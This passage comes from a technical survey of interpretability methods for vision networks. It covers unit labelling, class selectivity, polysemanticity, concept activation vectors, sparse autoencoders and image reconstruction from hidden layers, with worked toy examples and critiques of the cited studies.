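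This is stronger evidence than the IoU because it comes from new pictures and a different labelling. But it does not make the unit a reliable detector. If the unit were equally accurate on pictures with and without aeroplanes, it would exceed the threshold for 85.6% of aeroplane pictures and 14.4% of the rest. Since only 2 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes, about 1 in 85 of the pictures above the threshold would show one. The other 84 might share something with aeroplane pictures, such as open sky. Testing the unit on pictures of sky without aeroplanes could reveal this.

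Whether the network uses the unit to recognise airports is a separate question, which requires removing it.

### Are units special?

Naming units after concepts makes sense only if single units match concepts better than other directions in the layer's activation space do. Szegedy and colleagues argued in 2013 that they don't, because the images that most activated random weighted sums of units looked as coherent as those that most activated single units. In a network for handwritten digits, for example, the top images for one random sum shared a loop at the lower left.

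Bau and colleagues tested this idea by rotating the activations of the 256 units in AlexNet's conv5 layer. They replaced the activations *f*(*x*) with *Qf*(*x*), where *Q* is a random rotation of the 256-dimensional space, so each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old ones. If concepts were equally easy to find in every direction, the new units should have matched about as many concepts as the old ones, though not necessarily the same ones. Instead, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%, with smaller drops for smaller rotations.

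The squared weights in each of these sums add up to 1, so with 256 old units a typical weight is about 1/16. If a lamp unit's activation rises by 16, a typical new unit changes by only about 1, and the other 255 old units can easily hide that change.

The rotation loses no information. If *r* is the rotated representation and *g* is the rest of the network, then *g*(*Q*ᵀ*r*) gives exactly the same outputs as before. Linear probes are unaffected for the same reason. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers of a scene-classifying AlexNet from scratch, and accuracy was 51.7% with a rotation and 51.9% without one.

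The two results conflict mainly because they rest on different evidence. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the few pictures with the highest activations, while IoU is calculated over the whole collection. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a random combination of units that, judging by its top pictures, seemed to detect heads as consistently as a single unit did, but had a lower IoU.

The experiment therefore shows that units in these networks match nameable concepts better than random directions do, and that this alignment isn't necessary for accuracy. Training may favour the alignment because the step that sets negative values to zero acts on each unit separately, which makes units different from other directions. Zhou and Klindt also assumed non-negative activations, among other conditions, when they proved that single units recover single factors. Batch normalisation greatly reduced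 the number of detectors, and Bau and colleagues suspect that it helps training rotate the representation.

But random directions are a weak baseline, so the experiment doesn't rule out that a carefully chosen direction matches "lamp" much better than any unit does. It also tested only variants of AlexNet. And since a fifth of the detectors remained when units were replaced with random directions, those directions can match some concepts too.

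### Class selectivity

A simpler measure needs no concept labels. Class selectivity compares a unit's average activation for its preferred class, *μ*ₘₐₓ, with its average activation over all the other classes, *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, used the index

(*μ*ₘₐₓ − *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ) / (*μ*ₘₐₓ + *μ*ᵣₑₛₜ).

For a unit without negative activations, the index is 0 if all classes activate it equally and 1 if only one class activates it. Unit 1 in the made-up two-unit layer had activations of 3 for tabbies, 0 for huskies, 1 for taxis and 0 for buses. Its average over the three classes other than tabbies is 1/3, so its selectivity is (3 − 1/3)/(3 + 1/3) = 0.8.

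The index is a poor measure of whether a unit has a single meaning. In a network with 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to one breed of cat and one type of car, and to nothing else, has a selectivity of 0.998, because its average over the other classes is 1/999 of its average for the preferred class. A unit that responds equally to 100 breeds of dog has a selectivity of about 0.82, even though the single concept "dog" covers everything it responds to.

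High selectivity also doesn't make a unit important. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) removed units to look for traits that predict how much a unit contributes. Other researchers have trained networks to be less selective.

### Units with several meanings

The imaginary unit for cats and cars is *polysemantic*: it responds to several unrelated concepts. Such units are common in real networks. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generated pictures that strongly activate a given unit, and the picture for one hidden unit mixed a yellow dog with a bathtub. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives one explanation, which is that networks spread each feature over several units. A related idea, superposition, is that a layer stores more features than it has units.

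Network Dissection tends to hide polysemantic units, which respond to several distinct concepts, because it labels each unit with only the best-matching concept even when several pass the cut-off. One unit in GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, was labeled "airplane" but also responded to white ellipsoids. Another responded to both horses and dogs. It is hard to say whether these units are truly polysemantic, because the answer depends on what we count as a single concept. "White, elongated thing" covers both jets and ellipsoids, and "four-legged animal" covers both horses and dogs.

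Newer measures avoid a fixed list of concepts. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) collect the pictures that most activate a unit and pass them through a model such as CLIP, which turns each picture into a vector. A unit is clear if these vectors are close together, and polysemantic if they form distinct groups. In studies with more than 200 people, such scores correlated with human judgements at above 0.74.

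Dreyer and colleagues applied the scores to the second-to-last layers of popular ImageNet classifiers. Units in ResNets were clearer than those in vision transformers. Units in the narrow ResNet18 were more polysemantic, which fits the idea that concepts must share units when there are too few. The researchers also trained networks with a penalty on large activations, which leaves fewer units active for each picture. Units in these networks were clearer and less polysemantic.

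Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, report that polysemanticity increases with depth in ResNet-50. They cluster the 50 image patches that most activate a unit and multiply three scores: how well separated the clusters are, how well they match class labels, and how clearly CLIP can name them. The evidence for this trend is weak. They estimate the separation expected by chance by rotating the patches' vectors, but a rotation leaves all distances unchanged and so can't remove any clusters. Also, deeper layers encode the class more clearly, so a score that depends partly on matching class labels could rise with depth even if units became no more polysemantic.

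### Splitting a unit

A unit that responds to both dogs and the sea may receive the two signals from different units in the layer below. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses this to split units without changing the network's output.

If a unit computes 2*a* + 3*b*, where *a* is high for dogs and *b* is high for the sea, DUNE replaces it with two subunits, 2*a* and 3*b*, whose sum is the original activation. To decide how to split the unit, DUNE takes the inputs that most activate it, calculates how much each lower unit contributed to each activation, and clusters the inputs by these contributions. If no cluster clearly dominates a lower unit's contributions, DUNE divides that unit's weight equally among the subunits.

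Bağcı and colleagues applied this to the last layer of the vision transformer DINOv2. Their example is a unit that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. The table compares all the units before and after splitting. Higher scores mean the units are closer to one concept each.

| Measure | Original units | After splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of a unit's top pictures | 36.2 | 64.9 |
| How well one concept name predicts a unit's activation on all pictures | 10.5 | 34.1 |

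The first measure uses DINOv2's own representation to determine which pictures are similar, so it partly reflects which pictures the network represents similarly. The second is a stricter test because it includes weak activations. The low scores of the original units suggest that a single name describes them badly, and even the subunits score far below perfect.

A pilot test in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) suggests the same conclusion. An automated evaluation of pictures generated for 100 random units had a success rate of 28%.

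### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

A name is useful if it helps someone predict the unit's behaviour on new pictures. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether people could predict a unit's behaviour, without asking them to name it. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then chose which of two new pictures would activate the unit more, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

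The study covered 767 units in nine models and collected more than 130,000 answers. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million pictures. People were right about 80% of the time for every model. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and units in the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret than those in GoogLeNet.

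Even the 80% accuracy applies only to extreme cases, because the new pictures were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used pictures with slightly less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply. People seem to have learned what kind of picture activates a unit most strongly, but not how the unit responds to most pictures. Artificial pictures optimised to activate the unit helped less than photographs, and people who were given them scored close to chance in the harder test.

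Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice test. They replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what it detects. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the answers.

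This changes the comparison between models. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But ResNet-50 was 23 points above its own baseline and the transformer was 26 to 27 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baselines. If we divide each gain by the largest possible gain, ResNet-50 gets 23/40, or 58%, and the transformer 26.4/46.4, or 57%. The safest conclusion is that the test can't separate the two models.

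The same problem probably affects a much larger study by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). They replaced the participants with a program that picks the new picture most similar to the strongly activating examples. The program imitates the two-choice test, including the option of ruling out an answer. Its scores for single units had a correlation of 0.80 with human scores, close to the maximum that noise in the human data allows, and it correctly predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest. They applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 models and found that units in more accurate models tended to be less interpretable.

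### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the two-choice test with two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. After seeing examples, participants either clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected the activation to be highest, or described in their own words what the examples had in common. They compared six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

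The participants judged directions found by sparse autoencoders, not single units, because Colin and colleagues considered units too polysemantic to compare fairly. In the table, a click score of 50 is chance level. Agreement measures how similar the participants' descriptions were, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| Model | Learned from | Click score | Agreement | Confidence |
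|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.49 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 86 | 0.52 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.46 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | captions | 79.7 | 0.44 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | captions | 71.4 | 0.44 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, did better on both tasks than the four models of similar size that learned without class labels. The choice of pictures may have helped it, because Colin and colleagues selected the directions that mattered most for predicting ImageNet's classes, the kind of categories ViT-B learned from.

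Interpretability did not correlate significantly with accuracy on ImageNet, but with only six models a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. The best predictor of interpretability was how concentrated the activation was. People did better with models whose directions responded to a small region of the picture rather than to large parts of it.

Participants were most confident about DINOv2, yet they had the lowest click scores for it and agreed least about what its directions meant.

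## Concepts as directions and sparse combinations of units

Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment compared single units only with random directions. A well-chosen direction (a weighted sum of a layer's units) could still match a concept better than any single unit. One reason to expect this is that AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 units, while Network Dissection's list has 1,197 concepts. If every concept needed its own unit, the layer could represent only about a fifth of them.

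### Combining units

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made this counting argument and tested it on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Like Network Dissection, their method marks the positions where a unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. For each concept, they learned one weight per unit, added the weights of the units marked at each position, and predicted the concept wherever the sum was positive. They then compared this combination with the best single unit on new pictures.

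The combination outlined the concept at least as well as the best unit for 92% of concepts in the first layer and 76% in the fifth. In a second task, detecting whether a picture contained the concept, it did at least as well for 85% to 90% of concepts in all five layers. These percentages include ties, but the average scores also favoured combinations, with up to fourfold improvements for some colours. Many of the failures came from a lack of data. In the second task, a single fifth-layer unit did better for 133 concepts, but 103 of these had at most 20 positive training pictures, too few to learn 256 weights reliably.

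Detecting most concepts took only part of the layer. Accuracy stopped improving at about 50 units for most kinds of concept, and at about 15 for scenes. Units with large weights also tended to match the concept well on their own, so Network Dissection's labels identify some of the units that matter for a concept, but usually not all.

The learned weights also show which concepts share units. The vectors closest to the one for "dog" were those for "cat" (cosine 0.81) and "horse" (0.73). One fifth-layer unit responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The vector for "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was closest to the one for "sky", although the cosine was only 0.17.

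### Concept activation vectors

Net2Vec finds a direction for a concept but doesn't test whether the direction affects the network's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added such a test, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). To measure whether stripes matter for the class "zebra" at a given layer, a researcher does the following:

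1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets by their activations in the layer.
3. Scale the classifier's weight vector to length 1. This is the concept activation vector, *v*. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets and points to the striped side.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how quickly the zebra score rises as the activations *a* move along *v*. If *h* is the function that turns the layer's activations into the zebra score before softmax, this sensitivity is the directional derivative *S* = ∇*h*(*a*)·*v*.
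5. Count the zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. Their share is the TCAV score.

A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for almost every zebra picture, and a score near 0 means that it almost never does.

The first three steps are an ordinary linear probe, so the vector has the same weaknesses as other probes, including the class confound. These steps also produce a vector for any two sets of pictures, even random ones. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score failed this test.

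However, all 500 runs share the same concept pictures. Even a random set of 30 pictures differs slightly from the average picture, which would push all the scores in the same direction. A safer test replaces the concept pictures with random sets and compares the resulting scores with the real concept's, as Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) do in *Explaining Explainability*.

The made-up layer of tabbies, huskies, taxis and buses shows how to calculate a TCAV score and how it can mislead. The direction that separates furry from not furry weights both units equally, so *v* is about (0.71, 0.71). The tabby score was 3*a* − 4.5, where *a* is now the activation of unit 1. Its gradient is (3, 0), so *S* is about 2.1 for every picture and "furry" has a TCAV score of 1 for tabbies. But the taxi score was *a* − 0.5, so *S* is about 0.71 for every picture and "furry" also has a TCAV score of 1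 for taxis, even though taxis aren't furry.

A limitation of TCAV is that it measures one class score at a time. Moving a taxi's activations along *v* from (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5) raises the taxi score from 0.5 to 2, but it also raises the tabby and husky scores from −1.5 to 3, so the network no longer classifies the picture as a taxi. In the last hidden layer, a single vector can only give a TCAV score of 0 or 1, because the final layer is linear and the gradient is the same for every picture.

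Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks where they could independently check what the predictions relied on. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions. When they removed the captions, accuracy on cabs remained high, so the networks must have relied on the picture. The TCAV scores for the picture were also high. For cucumbers, networks trained with more wrong captions relied more on the picture, and their TCAV scores for the picture were higher.

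They also showed 50 people saliency maps for two of the networks. These maps highlight the pixels that most affect a class score. Participants identified the more important of the two cues only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is evidence against saliency maps, but it doesn't compare them directly with TCAV, because no participants judged the networks from TCAV scores.

### Separating a concept and adding it

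The direction that best separates pictures with a concept from those without it can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. TCAV finds the separating direction and treats it as the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

For example, suppose a layer has two units, and adding stripes to a picture raises both activations by 1. The picture's brightness adds −2, 0 or 2 to unit 1 and nothing to unit 2. Plain pictures then have activations of (−2, 0), (0, 0) or (2, 0), and striped ones have (−1, 1), (1, 1) or (3, 1). Unit 2 separates the two groups perfectly, while brightness makes unit 1 unreliable, so the best separating direction is (0, 1), even though stripes change the activations in the direction (1, 1).

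If the class score is unit 1 minus unit 2, its gradient is (1, −1). Adding stripes raises both units equally and leaves the score unchanged. But the derivative along the separating direction, (0, 1), is −1, so TCAV would indicate that stripes always lower the score. If brightness affected unit 2 instead, the separating direction would be (1, 0), and TCAV would indicate that stripes always raise the score.

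Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, analyse a similar example and propose fixing the problem by using the difference between the two groups' average activations. Here the averages are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the difference is exactly the change that stripes cause.

They tested both kinds of vector on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures. Their version had ten classes, each with one defining part, such as a particular wing or beak, and all other parts were random. An accurate network had to use the defining part, so its TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of averages always gave the most extreme score possible, while the separating vectors often gave less extreme ones. For ResNet18, all the methods gave extreme scores. The comparison measured only the distance from 0.5, so it treated a score of 0, which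 would mean that the defining part was evidence against its class, the same as a score of 1.

In a second test, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of pictures with and without a concept and recorded how the activations changed. In every convolutional layer of VGG16, on three datasets, the difference of averages was closer in direction to this change than the separating vector was. The separating vector was better at telling whether a picture contained the concept. They therefore recommend the separating vector for detecting concepts and the difference of averages for measuring or changing a concept's influence.

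The remedy works only if other properties of the pictures are unrelated to the concept. If the striped pictures in the example were also brighter, and brightness added 2 to unit 1, the difference of averages would be (3, 1). The derivative along it would be positive, so TCAV would again indicate an influence that stripes don't have.

### Layers, related concepts and positions

Nicolson and colleagues found that a concept's TCAV score can depend on the layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes appeared to have a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer but no influence in earlier layers. A linear classifier could detect stripes with at least 96% accuracy in all of these layers, so a failure to find the concept does not explain the difference.

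Nicolson and colleagues measured how often layers disagree about whether a concept has a positive or negative influence on a class. They scored agreement from 0, when the layers are evenly split, to 1, when all agree. For ResNet-50, the average score over 16 concepts and 6 classes was 0.87. But 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, which means at least a quarter of the layers contradicted the rest in those cases. They suspect that different layers represent different aspects of a concept, and recommend testing several layers.

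Related concepts cause another problem. Nicolson and colleagues generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes in which only triangles could be red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were more similar than in a set without this restriction, and "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". They argue that the network probably did not use red, because it recognised all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles. This argument is weak because red is real evidence of a triangle in these pictures, so a network could use it and still recognise triangles of other colours by their shape. Pictures of red striped squares would test whether the network uses red.

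The vector also depends on where the concept appears in the example pictures. In a convolutional layer, it has a weight for every unit at every position, so examples with stripes on the left produce a vector for "stripes on the left". This can be useful when a class depends on position. In a network with the class "striped triangles on the left", stripes on the left had a high score, while stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors.

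The choice of pictures without the concept also affects the resulting vector. For clinical features of skin lesions, such as irregular streaks, Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors trained against random pictures were only 50% to 65% accurate, so they also trained vectors against pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

### Scores that change between runs

A vector computed from a new sample of pictures will differ slightly, and so will the score. More pictures make the vector more stable, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) show in *α-TCAV* that they may not do the same for the score.

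Consider the sensitivity *S* of one zebra picture. Across repeated samples of *N* example pictures, it is roughly normally distributed with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²/*N*. The probability that it is positive is

Φ(√*N* *μ*/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If *μ*/*σ* is 0.1, this probability rises from 84% with 100 examples to 98% with 400. But if the concept has no influence, *μ* is 0 and the probability is 50% for any number of examples. TCAV counts only the sign of *S*, so a tiny change can turn the picture's contribution from 0 into 1. All the zebra pictures use the same vector, so many of them can flip at once.

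Schnoor and colleagues replace the count with a smooth function. In one version, each picture contributes Φ(*S*/*τ*), where *S* is its sensitivity and *τ* is the standard error of *S*. Under their assumptions, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With a standard error of 0.05, a sensitivity of 0.02 contributes 0.66 and one of −0.02 contributes 0.34, whereas ordinary TCAV would count them as 1 and 0.

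Smoothing reduces the variation but does not remove it. For a concept with no influence, *S*/*τ* follows a standard normal distribution, so the contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12 instead of 1/4, and more examples do not reduce it further. A milder version of the smoothing varies less but gives more conservative scores.

In tests on bird photographs, with ten attributes and ten species, smoothing made the scores more stable but hardly changed the ranking of concepts. The choice of comparison pictures could matter much more. When Schnoor and colleagues compared birds with and without an attribute within each species, the share of pictures with positive sensitivity could differ considerably from the share found when all species were pooled. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a pooled direction partly encodes the species.

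### More features than units

Concept activation vectors can only test concepts that someone has thought of and collected pictures for. A different approach looks for directions in the activations themselves and names them afterwards. It usually relies on the idea of *superposition*, which is that a layer stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. In symbols, the activations *x* of a layer with *n* units are

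*x* = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ *f*ⱼ,

where the *f*ⱼ are many more than *n* feature directions, and nearly all the strengths *a*ⱼ are zero for any one input.

Suppose a layer has two units that can take negative values, and stores three features in directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products of the activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative values to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, so the overlap causes no error. If the first two features are active together, each with strength 1, the same readout gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which identifies the right features but halves their strength. If all three are active with strength 1, they cancel out and the readout is 0 for each. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. It also makes some units polysemantic, because three features share two units.

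### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions from the activations alone. It has two parts. The encoder calculates strengths *z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as *x̂* = Σⱼ *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ + *b*, where the *d*ⱼ are the learned directions, or *dictionary*. There are often 16 to 64 times as many directions as units. Training minimises the average of

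‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σⱼ |*z*ⱼ|.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. Suppose the activations are (2, 2) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), all of length 1. The first two directions together rebuild the activations with strengths of 2 and 2, which gives a penalty of 4*λ*. The third rebuilds them alone with a strength of 2.83, which gives a penalty of 2.83*λ*, so training favours using only the third. Other designs drop the second term and allow only a fixed number of active features.

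Zhou and Klindt's theorem gives conditions under which a sparse code determines the true factors, but it does not guarantee that training an autoencoder will find those factors.

### Dictionaries in vision models

In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vision encoder. It turns the 1,024 activations for each patch of a picture into 32,768 features. They interpreted each feature from the pictures that activated it most, and linked the features to LLaVA-Next's answers to questions about pictures.

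Lim and colleagues gave the system a drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. It described a duck, although rabbit features were also active. When they switched off the duck features and strengthened the rabbit ones, it described a rabbit. In another picture, an elderly person stood with a walking frame, but features for wheelchairs and sitting were active and the system answered "sitting". Removing these features changed the answer to "standing". The researchers chose these cases by hand, so the results show that some features influence the answer but not how often this happens.

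Several features in a dictionary may represent the same concept, so removing only one can leave the concept in place. Lim and colleagues therefore group features with similar activation patterns before removing them.

A sparse autoencoder uses an encoder vector to measure a feature and a decoder vector to add it, whereas ordinary TCAV uses one direction for both. In the example with stripes and brightness, (0, 1) measures the strength of the stripes without interference from brightness, and (1, 1) is the vector that adds them.

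Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn such pairs by another method. They cluster the activations of image patches so that each patch belongs to only a few clusters. They read with the direction that identifies a cluster, and write with the direction in which the activations change as that reading rises. An extra term in the training loss aligns patches that are ambiguous about a concept with the network's uncertain class predictions. The method aims to find concepts that influence the output, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder only has to reconstruct the activations.

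On artificial data, this method recovered the true pairs. In real vision networks, its directions often matched human concepts substantially better than those from older ways of factoring the activations, such as principal component analysis. Doumanoglou and colleagues used Network Dissection to name the directions, which misses concepts outside its list.

Dictionaries can also show how features in different layers are connected. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, did this with cross-layer transcoders, which predict the output of each layer's feedforward network from sparse features in that layer and all earlier ones. If the decoder vector of an early feature points in the same direction as the encoder vector of a later one, the early feature tends to activate the later one. Vectors can overlap by accident, so Chen, Li and Peng multiply the strength of each link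 by how often the two features are active together. They call the resulting network of links a concept circuit.

In CLIP's circuit for a picture of a school bus, early features responded to colours and textures, such as "blue" and "grid". These led to features for wheels and windows, and then to "working vehicle" and "school bus". To check whether the links mattered, Chen, Li and Peng replaced the activations of the ten most strongly linked concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes with their averages. The table gives the accuracy before and after this replacement, along with two comparisons.

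| Model | Unchanged | Ten random concepts | Ten chosen by joint activity alone | Ten with the strongest links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60% | 66% | 50% | 22% |
| DINO | 76% | 73% | 72% | 62% |
| ViT (ordinary classifier) | 70% | 66% | 62% | 44% |

The random concepts are a weak baseline, because most were probably inactive in most of the pictures. Selecting concepts by joint activity gives a more informative comparison, because those concepts are often active. Removing the most strongly linked concepts was still much more harmful than removing those, so the links contain information about what the network uses.

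### Features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a dictionary whose features are easy to name has necessarily discovered what the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

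To score a feature, Heap and colleagues had another language model describe it from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to pick out the words that activated it in other texts. In the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. When they replaced the word vectors with fresh noise every time a word appeared, the scores dropped almost to chance.

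This may be because the input is already sparse, since each text contains only a few of the many possible words. A random network may preserve enough of that structure for an autoencoder to find it. A feature that responds only to the word "bus" is easy to describe, but it is not evidence that the network has learned anything about buses.

A different measurement did distinguish trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread across different words. In trained models, this spread increased in later layers, which is consistent with the features becoming more abstract. In random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few words. Ease of description therefore needs to be compared with a random-network baseline, as does the accuracy of a linear probe.

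In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for ease of description, compared with 0.90 for unrestricted ones. On a test of how well single features matched known concepts, they scored 0.69, compared with 0.72.

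The second version is a less strict test than it sounds. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in the main experiment's layer of 2,304 activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The restricted autoencoder could therefore have learned a great deal about the true features. The scores show that the usual measures are too lenient, but not that the unrestricted dictionaries are arbitrary.

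Stronger evidence comes from artificial data with known features. Korznikov and colleagues hid 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each example, and gave four autoencoder designs the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions; one found only 3 of the 3,200. With so many directions in so few dimensions, many different combinations of 20 can roughly rebuild an example, so good reconstruction does not show that an autoencoder has found the true features.

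This may also help explain why dictionaries change between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found that sparse autoencoders are highly sensitive to their starting weights and settings. A feature that appears in only one of several dictionaries for the same layer may be a product of that dictionary's training rather than something the network uses.

A stricter limit on the number of active features helped in the artificial data. The fourth design, TopK, keeps exactly the 20 strongest features for each example and recovered 99.9% of the true features. But when some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, TopK recovered only 43% and the other designs 7% to 9%. They recovered the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, so a concept's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the layer does not encode it.

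Neither Heap and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues tested vision models. Images are not made of words, so the features of a vision network with random weights could be harder to name. Image dictionaries therefore need their own comparison with random weights.

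## Turning hidden layers back into images

Probes and concept vectors test for one property at a time. Another approach is to reconstruct the whole image from a layer's activations and check which details the reconstruction preserves. If a decoder can restore a car's colour, the layer should still contain information about it, but if red and blue cars can produce exactly the same activations, the layer has discarded the colour.

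There are several ways to rebuild a picture, and they can give different results. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and a layer's only unit adds them up. An activation of 1 means that one pixel is white, but not which one. From this activation, a researcher could:

- search for any picture that produces it, and end up with either (1, 0) or (0, 1);
- train a decoder to minimise the squared error, which makes it output the average of the matching training pictures, (0.5, 0.5) if both are equally common;
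- sample from the matching pictures, and get each of them half the time.

Now suppose the left pixel is the white one in 90% of the matching training pictures. The decoder then outputs (0.9, 0.1) because it learned the likely position from those pictures, although the output looks as if the layer had recorded the position.

### Searching for a matching picture

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the search method to a close copy of AlexNet. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels of a picture *x* to reduce

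‖*Φ*(*x*) − *Φ*₀‖² / ‖*Φ*₀‖² + *λR*(*x*),

where *Φ*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations and *Φ*₀ for the activations to match. *R*(*x*) penalises extreme pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours natural-looking pictures.

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognisable photographs that became fuzzier with depth, and those from the later layers showed rearranged parts. For a flamingo, the search produced several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. With a much smaller *λ*, the activations still matched closely, but the results barely resembled natural images. How a reconstruction looks therefore depends on *R* as well as on the layer.

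### Training a decoder

In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. Because the decoders minimised squared error, their outputs approximated the average of all natural pictures that could have produced the activations. Blur in an output shows where those pictures differ.

The reconstruction error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the next layer, but the 1,000 class scores still contained information about colours and the rough positions of objects. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple green or blue, the decoder could recover the new colour from the scores alone. Most of this information was in the scores of classes outside the top five. Reizinger and colleagues' theorem also relies on small differences in class probabilities, which can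 show where a picture lies within its class.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the higher layers lost colour and position, probably in part because their search accepted approximate matches. At the last layer, the remaining mismatch averaged 8.5% of the typical distance between two pictures' scores, which may be enough to hide the small differences that reveal colour. A trained decoder can learn to use those differences.

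### Sampling the pictures a layer treats as equal

Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, sampled many pictures for the same activations. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, which compresses each picture into a code and rebuilds the picture from it.
2. Train an invertible network that takes the code and the layer's activations *z*, and outputs a vector *v*. Training pushes *v* towards a standard normal distribution that does not depend on *z*, so *v* should contain only what *z* leaves out.
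3. Keep *z* fixed, draw new values of *v*, run the invertible network backwards and decode the resulting codes into pictures.

The samples share the information that the layer kept and vary in what it discarded. In FaceNet, a face recognition network, samples from deeper layers varied more, especially in head pose. But glasses persisted at every layer, so the network seemed to encode them as part of a person's identity. Rombach and colleagues also edited photographs and found that FaceNet's output was particularly sensitive to changes in glasses and gender.

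They also sampled from the second-to-last layer of two ResNet-50 classifiers. For the standard ImageNet version, a patch of pure texture was enough to produce pictures of the matching class, while pictures with altered textures gave unrecognisable results. The other version, trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, relied on shape instead.

The samples cover only pictures that are likely under the autoencoder's training data. If all the training pictures of camels showed sand, the samples would too, even if the layer had discarded the background.

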